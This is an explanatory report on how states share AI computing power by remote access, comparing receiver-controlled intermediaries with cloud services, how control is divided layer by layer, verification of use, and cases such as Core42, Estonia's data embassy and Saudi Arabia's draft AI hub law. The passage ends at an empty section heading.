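# Sharing AI computing power with other states by remote access: who controls the hardware and how its use is verified

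## What does it mean to share computing power without shipping chips?

A state that hosts AI data centres (the sending state) can let institutions, firms or researchers in another country (the receiving state) use them over a network. The chips stay in the data centre, and users send it instructions and data and get results back. The main alternative is physical transfer, in which the sending state ships chips to the receiving state. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of remote access: an institution of the receiving state runs part of a data centre on the sending state's soil, or the receiving state uses an ordinary cloud service.

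The resource being shared is compute, the processing power of chips built for AI. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting the numbers as they go. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of similar work that adapts an existing model's behaviour, for instance to a particular language or profession. Inference is the use of the model to answer questions or do work, and it also takes compute, so even a country that only wants to use AI needs some. All three consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and AI chips are fast because they do huge numbers of these at the same time. Even a medium-sized model usually needs several chips working together, so a data centre wires thousands of them into one system and supplies the electricity and cooling.

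### Why compute is scarce, and where it is

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a regularly updated overview by the research group Epoch AI. Demand still exceeds supply, even though the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the world's stock of AI compute is 17.1 million H100-equivalents. This unit is based on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so a chip that performs twice as many operations per second counts as two.

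Most AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined had under a fifth. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% of new compute for 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

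Many countries have no AI computing power of their own. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census by Oxford researchers, who counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large interconnected data centres. They found AI chips in 132 of these regions, spread over 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had hardware for training. Africa holds less than 1% of the world's AI compute, according to a benchmarking exercise cited in *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on the harms of language models.

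Where chips are located, who owns them and who uses them are separate facts. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many large systems are open to customers over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting both the chips inside the country, including smuggled ones, and the chips that Chinese users can reach abroad. It gives remote access as one of the two main reasons the estimate is so uncertain. Remote use of foreign compute is therefore already happening, on a scale that outsiders cannot measure well.

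### Benefit sharing and the motives behind it

Giving another country access to computing power is one form of benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider societal benefits. The paper groups the motives for benefit sharing into economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical aims.

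One motive for sharing is economic growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on course for 2030. AI could raise productivity in poorer countries, but richer countries may gain sooner, and automation could erode poorer countries' current advantage in labour-intensive work. Dennis and colleagues accept that markets might spread the benefits anyway, since the best-known chatbots are already available in most countries. They claim only that deliberate sharing would make the spread faster and more likely.

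Technological self-determination is a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, without undue outside control. The worry is that poorer countries will come to run critical services on systems that a few rich countries control, and have little say over how those systems work.

States at the frontier of AI are the main ones with geopolitical motives for sharing compute. Such a state could make access conditional on joining safety agreements, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme tied the spread of civilian nuclear technology to limits on its dangers. It could also use access to win allies and customers, or to persuade lagging states that they need not race to build powerful systems of their own. This attempt at persuasion may backfire, because some models of AI competition suggest that sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough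 to the leader to make racing worthwhile, and compute looks like an obvious candidate.

A sending state that can threaten to cut off access can use that threat to pressure the recipient. This may be part of the attraction for a government with geopolitical aims, but it is the scheme's main flaw for anyone who cares about self-determination. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between motives and do not claim to resolve it.

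*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing differently, as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Compute provided with no check on its use would hardly meet this definition. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that the word "sharing" itself may mirror dependency. Governments of what the paper calls the Global Majority, roughly the world outside the rich West, want control over AI as well as access to it. The paper cites discouraging precedents from medical research, where countries that supply genetic material usually fail to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in return.

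### Chips, compute, models or money

States can share AI at several stages between chip production and the final profit. The table is based on the options that Harack and colleagues examine.

| What the sending state provides | Where the chips are | What the receiving state can do | What the parties may need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Receiving state | Anything the chips allow | That the right chips arrive untampered, and that nobody resells them |
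| Remote compute | Sending state | Train, fine-tune and run models of its own choosing | Who uses it and for what; that the host does not steal data or degrade the service |
| A finished model, handed over | Wherever the receiving state has chips | Run the model and adapt it | How the developer trained it; that the receiving state guards it against theft |
| Queries to a model over the internet | Sending state | Send requests and get answers | That the provider serves the agreed model, and that nobody resells access |
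| Money | Not applicable | Buy what it likes | The accounts that determine the payment |

A user abroad has very different powers with remote compute than with queries to a finished model, although both connect the user to a data centre in the sending state. Someone who queries a finished model gets answers from it, but the developer decides which model replies, what it refuses to do and which countries may connect. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable to users in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

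Remote access lets people run their own work on someone else's machines. A health ministry could train a small model on its own records, or fine-tune an open-weight model (one that anyone may download) in a language that commercial models handle badly, and then run the result as a public service. Unless the agreement forbids it, the ministry could also copy the finished model and run it elsewhere, so it would still have the model if its access ended. Dennis and colleagues expect local developers to care more than foreign ones about regional diseases, local farming methods and software for places with patchy internet. Compute is the most obvious thing these local developers lack.

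Cloud services differ in how directly users can work with the hardware. Infrastructure-as-a-service offers virtual machines on which technically skilled users can install the software they want. Platform-as-a-service adds ready-made tools, which make it easier to use but less suited to unusual designs.

Shared compute does not put a receiving state at the frontier of AI development. The compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, and Google spent $191 million on compute for Gemini Ultra. Overall AI capital expenditure has since grown and is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A compute grant of ordinary size is enough for fine-tuning, inference and training smaller models, which are probably more useful to most receiving states anyway.

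### Why each side might want it, or not

Harack and colleagues note that remote access lets the sending state earn money from exporting computation without giving up physical or legal control of the hardware. The state can also grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access as circumstances change, which it can't do with chips it has already shipped. Chips that cross borders are also hard to track. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China has.

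Keeping the chips at home rules out that kind of loss, but the wrong people can still use them if they get hold of an account. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely from anywhere.

The receiving state, for its part, avoids a large investment that it could not easily sell again. Its users can take more compute when they need it and less when they do not. Harack and colleagues doubt that most states could build AI data centres within the next several years at all, because of the energy, engineering and institutions required. The pace of the market adds to the risk of buying. When the capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, a fixed stock of chips soon becomes a small and dated part of the world's supply. (Remote compute does need a good connection, and about a third of the world's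 people have no reliable internet. A well-connected university can use a foreign data centre even so, but the services it builds there will not reach everyone.)

Advocates of local infrastructure have several replies, some of them good. The most obvious is that remote access creates dependence. If the state providing the compute reneges, a country that had planned around it could end up more vulnerable than if it had been promised nothing. Conditions on access can do similar damage. Dennis and colleagues say that bans on developing competing models and requirements to use only the provider's cloud would stunt a country's own capabilities.

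Remote compute requires the receiving state to send its data abroad, and governments see control over what crosses their borders as part of sovereignty. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces this idea to the political scientist Stephen Krasner's concept of "interdependence sovereignty", which in digital policy now centres on cross-border data flows. Some scholars cited in *LLM Harms* call it digital colonialism when training data flows north and southern countries rent compute back at premium prices.

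A country that rents compute abroad also gets no construction work and no staff who know how to run a large data centre. Dennis and colleagues consider chip manufacturing out of reach for most newcomers, but they think developing economies could plausibly break into building and managing data centres. Remote access leaves that work in the sending state. Hosting may also bring bargaining power. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes interviews on AI policy, has aired the case for "compute-for-access", in which middle powers build data centres at home to serve the leading AI companies' customers in return for access to the best models.

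The argument for building data centres locally is weakest when it promises independence. Nvidia's chief executive says every country needs "sovereign AI", and Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* points out that this is also an argument for buying Nvidia's products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined sovereign AI products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI. It found that they give countries more domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange their dependence on foreign firms. A national data centre full of American chips still needs replacements, software updates and, depending on the country, export licences. It does bring skills, jobs and the jurisdiction of local courts. These benefits may well justify the cost for a state with spare electricity and capital, which can also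 rent compute abroad while it builds. A state with neither usually has no realistic alternative to remote compute.

### Measuring compute, and proving how someone used it

Any agreement on compute needs units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The power of a chip, by contrast, is a rate. US export controls express it as total processing performance (TPP):

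TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

TPP includes bit length because a chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the product stays roughly the same at either length. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. A thousand such chips, running for thirty days at 40% of full speed, perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference between the two measures matters for remote access because TPP measures the capability of a chip, which customs officers can stop at a border, while FLOP measure the computation, which is all that a customer abroad receives when renting those thousand chips for a month.

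The parties to an agreement also need a way to check compliance. Harack and colleagues call the party that must show it follows the rules the prover, and the party that checks the verifier. Under remote access, each state is both. The sending state wants evidence that the receiving state is not reselling access or training something forbidden, while the receiving state wants evidence that the host is not copying its data or quietly supplying less compute than promised.

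Both states face the difficulty that a prover can easily show that it ran a permitted job but can hardly show that it never ran a forbidden one. Compute is finite, which helps because the sending state can know how many chips it has set aside and how long they ran. Each hour of use that the receiving state can account for then leaves less time for hidden work.

Accounting for use, however, means revealing something about it, and evidence that would satisfy a verifier may also expose secrets the prover has good reason to keep. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have had to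 look into the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. Narrower evidence reduces the conflict, and a method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else would remove it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could bring AI agreements close to having such a method.

Remote compute makes the conflict between verification and secrecy unusually direct, because the receiving state's data and models sit on machines in the sending state's territory. A host that can read every job can check thoroughly whether the rules are being followed, but the receiving state then has no secrets from it. If the host can't read any of the jobs, it has to take the receiving state's word that it is following the rules.

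## How do the two arrangements divide control?

Who runs the machines largely determines how much of a foreign user's work a host can read and how much it has to take on trust. Harack and colleagues distinguish the two forms of remote access by who runs the machines. Their account takes up about 400 words of a report of more than 160 pages and leaves most of the detail to other chapters.

Under a receiver-controlled intermediary, the sending state gives agents of the receiving state direct access to a data centre or part of one. The sending state could install controls on the equipment that both sides can verify, such as seals that reveal tampering. The receiving state would need auditable systems to prevent anyone from passing on or reselling access. It may also need to control its personnel so that only authorised institutions, such as government agencies or strategic industries, use the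 compute. The sending state may also want to check that computations follow agreed rules.

Under a cloud service, the sending state has more to prove. It could show that its equipment prevents it from stealing the user's data or degrading the service. Checks on how the compute is used and whether it is resold may still be necessary.

The burden of proof therefore tends to fall on whoever runs the machines, since that party knows best what happened on them, and it can be hard to meet. An intermediary can let an auditor inspect its register of users, but Harack and colleagues point out that an institution could keep a second, secret system alongside the one it shows.

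The chips stay in the sending state under both arrangements, which differ only in what Harack and colleagues call "local management". "Direct access" could mean that the receiving state's engineers work in the building and replace broken parts, or that they log in from their own capital with full privileges. Harack and colleagues also do not specify who would own the chips under the intermediary arrangement, or who would hold the encryption keys.

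### Control, layer by layer

Different parties can control different parts of a data centre. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the user of computing infrastructure from the host that makes it available, the integrator that sets it up and the developers of its hardware and system software. One organisation can fill several of these roles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that states may likewise seek sovereignty over some components of AI technology and rely on foreign providers for others. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries map their dependencies layer by layer.

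The table shows how the two forms of remote access divide control, with physical transfer for comparison. It assumes that the cloud provider is a company from the sending state. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are inferences from how data centres usually work, and none of the cited works states them outright.

| Layer | Receiver-controlled intermediary | Cloud service | Physical transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
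| Territory and law | Sending state; the receiving state also has a claim over its own institution† | Sending state | Receiving state; also the home state of any foreign operator |
| Building and power | Sending state or a firm there† | Provider | Receiving state or a firm there† |
| Ownership of the chips | A firm in the sending state leases them out, or the receiving state buys them† | Provider | The buyer in the receiving state† |
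| Firmware (built-in software that starts and runs the hardware) and updates | Manufacturer writes them, intermediary installs them† | Manufacturer writes them, provider installs them† | Manufacturer writes them, local operator installs them† |
| Administrator rights | Intermediary | Provider; the customer has rights only over what it rents | Local operator† |
| Network | Intermediary inside the facility†; the sending state can monitor the link to the outside | Provider | Local operator† |
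| Job scheduling (which work runs on which chips, and when) | Intermediary† | Customer or provider, depending on the grade of service | Local operator† |
| Encryption keys | Receiving state† | Customer or provider, depending on the contract† | Receiving state† |
| Admission of users | Receiving state, within the agreement | Provider, within the sending state's law | Receiving state, within any conditions of the transfer |

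Two legal principles bear on the top row. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil, and under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using data up to late 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. These are rough estimates, because about half of the projects had no identifiable operator. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. A foreign government may therefore still have authority over chips on the receiving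 state's own soil.

An intermediary reverses this situation, because the receiving state has a nationality claim over an institution on another state's territory. With a cloud service, both principles favour the sending state if the provider is one of its own companies. If it is not, a third government is involved. For example, a ministry that rents machines in Norway from an American company has to consider both Norwegian and American law. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements as well as on a legal claim.

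States can change the legal layer by agreement. Harack and colleagues compare a facility under foreign control to an embassy, which its own state usually guards. Even then, the host could limit which people and equipment enter, monitor the signals that leave the site and, in the extreme case, seize the facility. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes a faster route than a treaty, in which the host passes a law that lets foreign organisations operate under their home country's legal protections. Computer Weekly reports on a scheme that bases jurisdiction on agreements between governments instead of the location of servers. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* warns that such embassies, which hold a state's critical data abroad, risk being "all form, no substance". The warning seems fair for any agreement that covers only the top row of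 the table, since a treaty does not by itself change who has the administrator's password.

A landlord who controls the building and its power supply can stop every job in the facility by switching off the electricity, but can't stop just one. A cloud provider can be more selective. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists ways it can respond to a customer who breaks the rules, including reducing the customer's compute, turning off a particular workload or refusing access altogether. A sending state that hands machines to a foreign intermediary loses these selective controls unless it negotiates technical controls to replace them. This protects the receiving state from minor interference, but a dispute over one suspicious job could put the whole facility at risk of a shutdown.

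Owning the chips probably matters less than it seems to. A receiving state could buy chips and keep them in the sending state, renting only floor space and electricity. It would decide when to replace them, but it could not take them home without the sending state's permission. A lease would suit a sending state that wants to keep legal control of the hardware.

Control over firmware differs least between the three arrangements, because the manufacturer supplies it in each. The operator chooses when to install updates, but refusing them leaves known security holes open. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that an arrangement between two states may still depend on private subcontractors, support teams and software-update channels. It advises governments to find out which of these could be used as leverage.

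In practice, an intermediary and a cloud service differ mainly in who has administrator rights. An administrator can create accounts, install software and, on an ordinary machine, read what is in memory. Cloud customers have these powers only over what they rent. According to *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), anything a cloud allows its users to do must eventually become a request to the provider's interface. The provider therefore decides what customers can request, and it can log their requests. With an intermediary, the receiving state's own engineers set these limits.

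Those engineers could also configure the connections between chips inside the facility, but traffic to and from the receiving state has to cross the host's territory. Encryption hides the content of that traffic but not its timing or volume.

Dividing control between provider and customer makes the machines less efficient. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* that providers often withhold details such as the network's layout, for commercial reasons or to stay free to change it. Customers then have to guess how best to spread their work over the chips, while providers know too little about the work to help. In one system the paper cites, better choices about how chips exchange data improved communication performance 2.4-fold. Canini and colleagues propose that customers keep the slower, strategic decisions, such as how many machines to use,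 and leave split-second ones to the provider. This would speed up the work by giving the provider more control. An intermediary would not face this trade-off because its engineers would see both the jobs and the hardware, though they would need the skill to use that information.

Whoever holds the encryption keys decides who can read stored data. The Tony Blair Institute lists cryptographic controls, identity governance, access management and the ability to audit among the functions a state should never delegate to a host or provider. The World Economic Forum wants hosts to permit end-to-end encryption without giving keys to intermediaries. A receiving state can keep its own keys for stored data under either form of remote access. Data is harder to protect during a computation because chips ordinarily process it unencrypted, and a machine's administrator can then read it unless the hardware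 supports confidential computing.

### Grades of cloud service

"Cloud service" covers several products that give the customer different amounts of control. Customers get the most control by renting whole machines, often called bare metal. The customer installs its own operating system and shares the processors with nobody. The provider keeps control of the building, the network and usually a small management computer in each machine, which can restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely.

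A virtual machine is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a complete computer. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor beneath the virtual machines to divide the hardware between customers. The hypervisor can pause or copy the virtual machines and read their memory unless that memory is specially protected. Canini and colleagues note that customers of rented infrastructure have to assign their own jobs to machines and recover from failures themselves.

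Managed platforms, such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker, take over most of this work. The customer supplies data and a training program or a few settings, and the platform finds machines and scales up the job. Canini and colleagues report that customers of such platforms can see little of what the hardware is doing. Moving to another provider is also harder because each platform has its own interfaces.

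Software-as-a-service is at the far end, where the provider also handles updates, maintenance and corrections, as *Deep Learning Model Deployment in Multiple Cloud Providers* (2025) explains. Querying a finished AI model is an example. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of compute provision, which requires that customers have enough flexibility to decide how they use the hardware.

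More control also means more work, and administrator rights are of little use to a state that has nobody to exercise them. A country with three experienced engineers may get a better model from a managed platform than from a thousand bare machines, and a receiver-controlled intermediary would need many more than three people.

A customer's control depends on the contract as well as the grade of service. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), cloud providers commonly bill AI compute by the chip-hour and charge separately for storage and network use. Larger customers can get dedicated capacity by committing to a minimum annual spend. They then no longer compete for machines each day, but the provider still runs the hardware.

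### Mixed forms

A dedicated-capacity contract allows a simple mixed form. Suppose a receiving state's science agency reserves 1,000 chips from a foreign provider and divides the time among its universities. The agency decides who gets access and whose work comes first, while the provider runs everything else. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for compute that several states pool, where users could qualify by location or by whether their work would benefit poorer countries. By the test of direct access that Harack and colleagues use, the agency's arrangement is still a cloud service because the agency does not operate the machines it allocates, although an official might well call the agency an intermediary.

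Conversely, a receiving state could control the site while a foreign company operates the machines. Google sells a version of its cloud as racks of machines that can stand on a customer's premises without any connection to outside networks, and *Cascadia* (2026) notes that the vendor operates them. A state that owned and guarded a facility abroad but left its administration to a foreign company would control the most visible layers without controlling those that matter most for secrecy.

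The governing law can also vary separately. The World Economic Forum distinguishes private hubs, which operate exclusively under the foreign state's law, from virtual hubs, where foreign work runs under foreign legal authority in a shared environment. Physical control can be joint. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre where nothing enters or leaves unless both parties agree.

The labels are therefore a poor guide to what a state is getting, and negotiators would do better to go through the table row by row. If a receiving state can win control of only a few items, the keys and the admission of users are good choices, because both are cheap to run and neither requires staff abroad.

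### A health ministry trains a model abroad

Suppose that a health ministry has the records of five million patients and wants a model that can summarise them and flag dangerous combinations of drugs. It starts from an open-weight model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). If a record averages 20,000 tokens (word fragments), the training text contains 100 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

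6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

A chip with a TPP of 16,000, running 16-bit operations at 40% of full speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The training run would take about 2,900 chip-hours, or just under two days on 64 such chips. The ministry requests 64 chips for two weeks, which leaves time for trial runs and failures.

Under a receiver-controlled intermediary, the ministry sends its request to an institution of its own government. Officials there weigh the project against other national uses and record the decision for later audits. The sending state has to be told about the job only if the agreement requires it. Under a cloud service, the ministry applies to a foreign company, which checks who the customer is and can decline the request or offer fewer chips.

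The ministry then prepares the data in much the same way for both arrangements. It removes names and addresses and confirms that national law allows the remaining information to go abroad. It encrypts the files with a key it generates itself, so anyone who copies them in transit cannot read them. The text comes to about 400 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in an hour.

The two arrangements differ most during training, because training requires the records in readable form. The intermediary's engineers load the key onto machines they administer. Staff of the sending state have no accounts on these machines, although they can see how much electricity the facility draws and how much data passes through its outside connection. With a cloud service, the ministry releases the key to rented machines, and the provider could in principle read the records from memory. Heim and colleagues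 point out that providers already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, but would need direct access to a customer's code and data to check something like the type of training data. Unless the ministry pays for confidential computing, only the provider's contract, its reputation and the law keep it from reading the records.

Suppose a chip fails on the second night. The intermediary's engineers replace it and restart the job from the last saved copy, if the host allows the spare part into the building. On rented virtual machines, the provider supplies another machine and the ministry's own staff restart the job. A managed platform may do both without any action by the ministry's staff.

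The finished model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the ministry can download it and run it at home. Models sometimes memorise passages of their training text, so the ministry has to guard this one as carefully as the records. The sending state may want to inspect the model before it leaves. Harack and colleagues describe equipment that encrypts everything leaving a data centre with one key from each side, so that the ministry could not open its model until the sending state released its key. The two states could agree to use this equipment under either arrangement.

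To delete its data at the end, the ministry destroys every copy of its encryption key, which makes any encrypted files left abroad unreadable, including forgotten backups. Readable copies may remain in memory or on temporary disks. The intermediary's engineers can wipe these themselves and, if the host allows it, shred the disks in front of a ministry official. A cloud customer has to request deletion through the provider's interface and trust the provider that no copy survives. The provider will also keep its billing records, which show that the ministry used 64 chips for two weeks.

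Deleting data does not erase what people remember of it. Harack and colleagues make this point about human inspectors, whose memories cannot be verifiably wiped as a computer's can. Under the intermediary, the people who could have read the patients' records work for the patients' own government, whereas under a cloud service they work for a foreign company and the ministry may never learn their names.

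## Which existing arrangements come closest?

None of the best-known arrangements would give the health ministry the intermediary described above, with AI chips that its own government's engineers run on foreign soil. The pieces exist separately, though. An Emirati company owns and runs large AI data centres in the United States as a commercial tenant. Estonia has near-diplomatic protection for a server room in Luxembourg, which stores backups. Several European countries hand out their own shares of time on a supercomputer in Finland. The table compares these cases with a Saudi proposal that would combine the first two. (Firms also rent compute across borders, Chinese ones included, but as private customers.)

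| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who admits users | What the host can check | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core42's data centres in the United States | Core42 | Core42 | Whatever ordinary US law allows | Main site grew from 18 to 60 megawatts |
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | Estonia | Estonia | The equipment that goes in, but not its use | Running since 2019 |
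| Private hub under the Saudi draft law | Open; the guest country operates them | Guest country | Little; the guest country answers for its own compliance | Not enacted |
| LUMI supercomputer in Finland | A joint European body | Each partner country, for its own share | Hours used | Successor due in 2027 |

### An Emirati company in New York state

Core42 is the infrastructure arm of G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's backers include the Emirati royal Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). Core42's main American site is Lake Mariner in New York state, where it announced an increase from 18 to 60 megawatts (MW) in June 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* puts the site's capital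 cost at $2.2 billion and its computing power at about 72,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 0.4% of the world's AI compute. The health ministry's training run would occupy the whole site for about two and a half minutes, if such a small job could use that many chips at once.

The landlord, an American company called TeraWulf, agreed to supply more than 70 MW of ready-to-use space and to customise the halls for Core42's machines. Core42 owns the chips, and Epoch AI thinks G42 probably uses them. The lease runs for ten years with an option on another 135 MW, according to Middle East AI News' *Core42 US footprint expands, adding 20MW in Minneapolis*.

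Core42 also has machines in Dallas, Minneapolis, and Sunnyvale and Stockton in California, according to w.media's *Core42 expands Buffalo, NY capacity by 42 MW* (2026). They include Condor Galaxy, a group of supercomputers it developed with the American chip company Cerebras. In May 2026 it took another 20 MW of capacity in central Minneapolis, in a converted office building where another company also has offices.

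Even for a paying tenant, working capacity has lagged behind what was promised. The landlord planned to hand over the Lake Mariner space in phases by the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI dates the first large building to about October 2025 and the second to March 2026. It also reports that drone footage from May showed the second building's cooling fans were not moving, which suggests the machines there were not yet in use.

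Core42 is good evidence that a state will let a foreign, state-linked company own and run advanced AI chips on its soil, but much weaker evidence about sharing compute with a foreign state. Core42 says its customers are very large cloud companies, AI firms and other big businesses, and Bloomberg Law describes the Minneapolis lease as part of a push to compete for AI business in the United States. Neither The National nor Epoch AI identifies an Emirati ministry or university among the users, though some of the compute may well serve people in the Emirates.

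Neither mentions any special inspection by the American government, or any immunity from it. Core42 is presumably subject to court orders like any other tenant. The Emirates is also an unusual receiving state because it can afford the chips and has American permission to import them. A country without the money or the permission would have much less bargaining power.

### Data embassies

Estonia has the legal protection that Core42 seems to lack. After large cyberattacks in 2007, its government wanted a backup abroad, and in 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy" there. Euronews (2019) described the embassy as just a room full of servers, holding the data Estonia would need to keep core public services running if an attack wiped out the machines at home. The room is in a data centre that the Luxembourg government owns, but an Estonian authority is responsible for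 its security, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI).

The treaty's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Estonia owns the equipment and leases the room from Luxembourg. Luxembourg officials, including police and judges, may not enter without Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes only in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg may not search the room or seize anything in it. The stored data counts as Estonian state archives, so it has the same protection wherever on the equipment it is stored. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

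Luxembourg's explanatory note states that the centre is not legally an embassy. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, went further than the treaty when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The immunities cover rooms, machines and data but not people, so an engineer who flies in from Tallinn to replace a disk has no special protection. This hardly matters for a room of backups that few people need to visit. But a large AI data centre needs technicians every day, and a host that wanted to apply pressure could start by targeting them.

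The treaty would also be a poor model for a host that wants to know how its guest uses the machines. Estonia may not use the room for anything incompatible with the treaty's purpose, which is to host Estonia's data and information systems, but Luxembourg has given up the right to go in and check. Luxembourg does appear to have some control over the equipment, because the two governments have to agree on what is installed. That is probably enough for storage, since ordinary storage servers can't train a large AI model. With AI chips, an agreed list would limit how much the guest could compute, but the host still wouldn't know what it computed. Disputes go to three arbitrators whose decision is final, and the host would need some evidence to put before them.

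Estonia has better protection against eviction. Either state may end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment to an authorised Estonian representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, for example after an invasion, it must guard them as it guards its own archives.

Monaco opened a similar e-embassy in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The idea has not spread much further. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf state has one, although the Emirates has pursued the idea. Jesse Marks, a consultant whom it interviewed, thinks the obstacle is that a host has to accept sensitive work on its territory that it cannot see. This was less of a problem for Luxembourg because Estonia is its ally in the EU and NATO, Monaco is tiny, and backups of government records give a host little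 to worry about.

Saudi Arabia proposed a more ambitious version in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law that covers the processing of foreign data as well as its storage. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies With Publication of Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025) describes the draft in detail, including the private and virtual hubs mentioned earlier. A private hub would be a data centre, or a clearly separated part of one, that a foreign government operates for its sole use. This is almost exactly a receiver-controlled intermediary. A virtual hub would be a cloud service, with foreign courts deciding disputes over customers' content. In an intermediate type, the extended hub, an outside company would operate the site under an arrangement with the guest country.

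The guest country would be responsible for ensuring that its hub complies with restrictions on technology use. In a private hub, it would therefore be checking its own compliance, even if it had violations to hide.

Saudi Arabia's draft law would let it end a hosting arrangement much more easily than Luxembourg can. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Council of Ministers could terminate any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. The law would then continue to apply for only 120 days. A guest could copy out its data and models in that time, but it might struggle to find several thousand replacement chips. Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

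Bahrain already has a law of this kind, which lets foreign law govern designated cloud environments with case-by-case approval. The World Economic Forum gives the example of data in Bahrain that remains under Swiss law. The Forum describes these newer models as covering computation too, but for non-sensitive data, which would probably rule out the health ministry's records.

Companies have also begun to sell the idea. In January, G42 (2026) announced a "digital embassies" framework, under which agreements between governments would settle whose law applies. Core42 would run the controls on access, data handling and security at its own clusters, including those in North America. A ministry that bought this service at Lake Mariner would have an American landlord and an Emirati administrator, though on paper its own country's law would apply. It would still be a cloud customer, because it would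 not run the machines. The legal promise would also offer little protection unless the United States agreed to it, since G42 cannot bind American courts. Digital embassies had yet to be widely adopted at the time of the launch (Semafor, *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments*, 2026).

### National shares of a supercomputer

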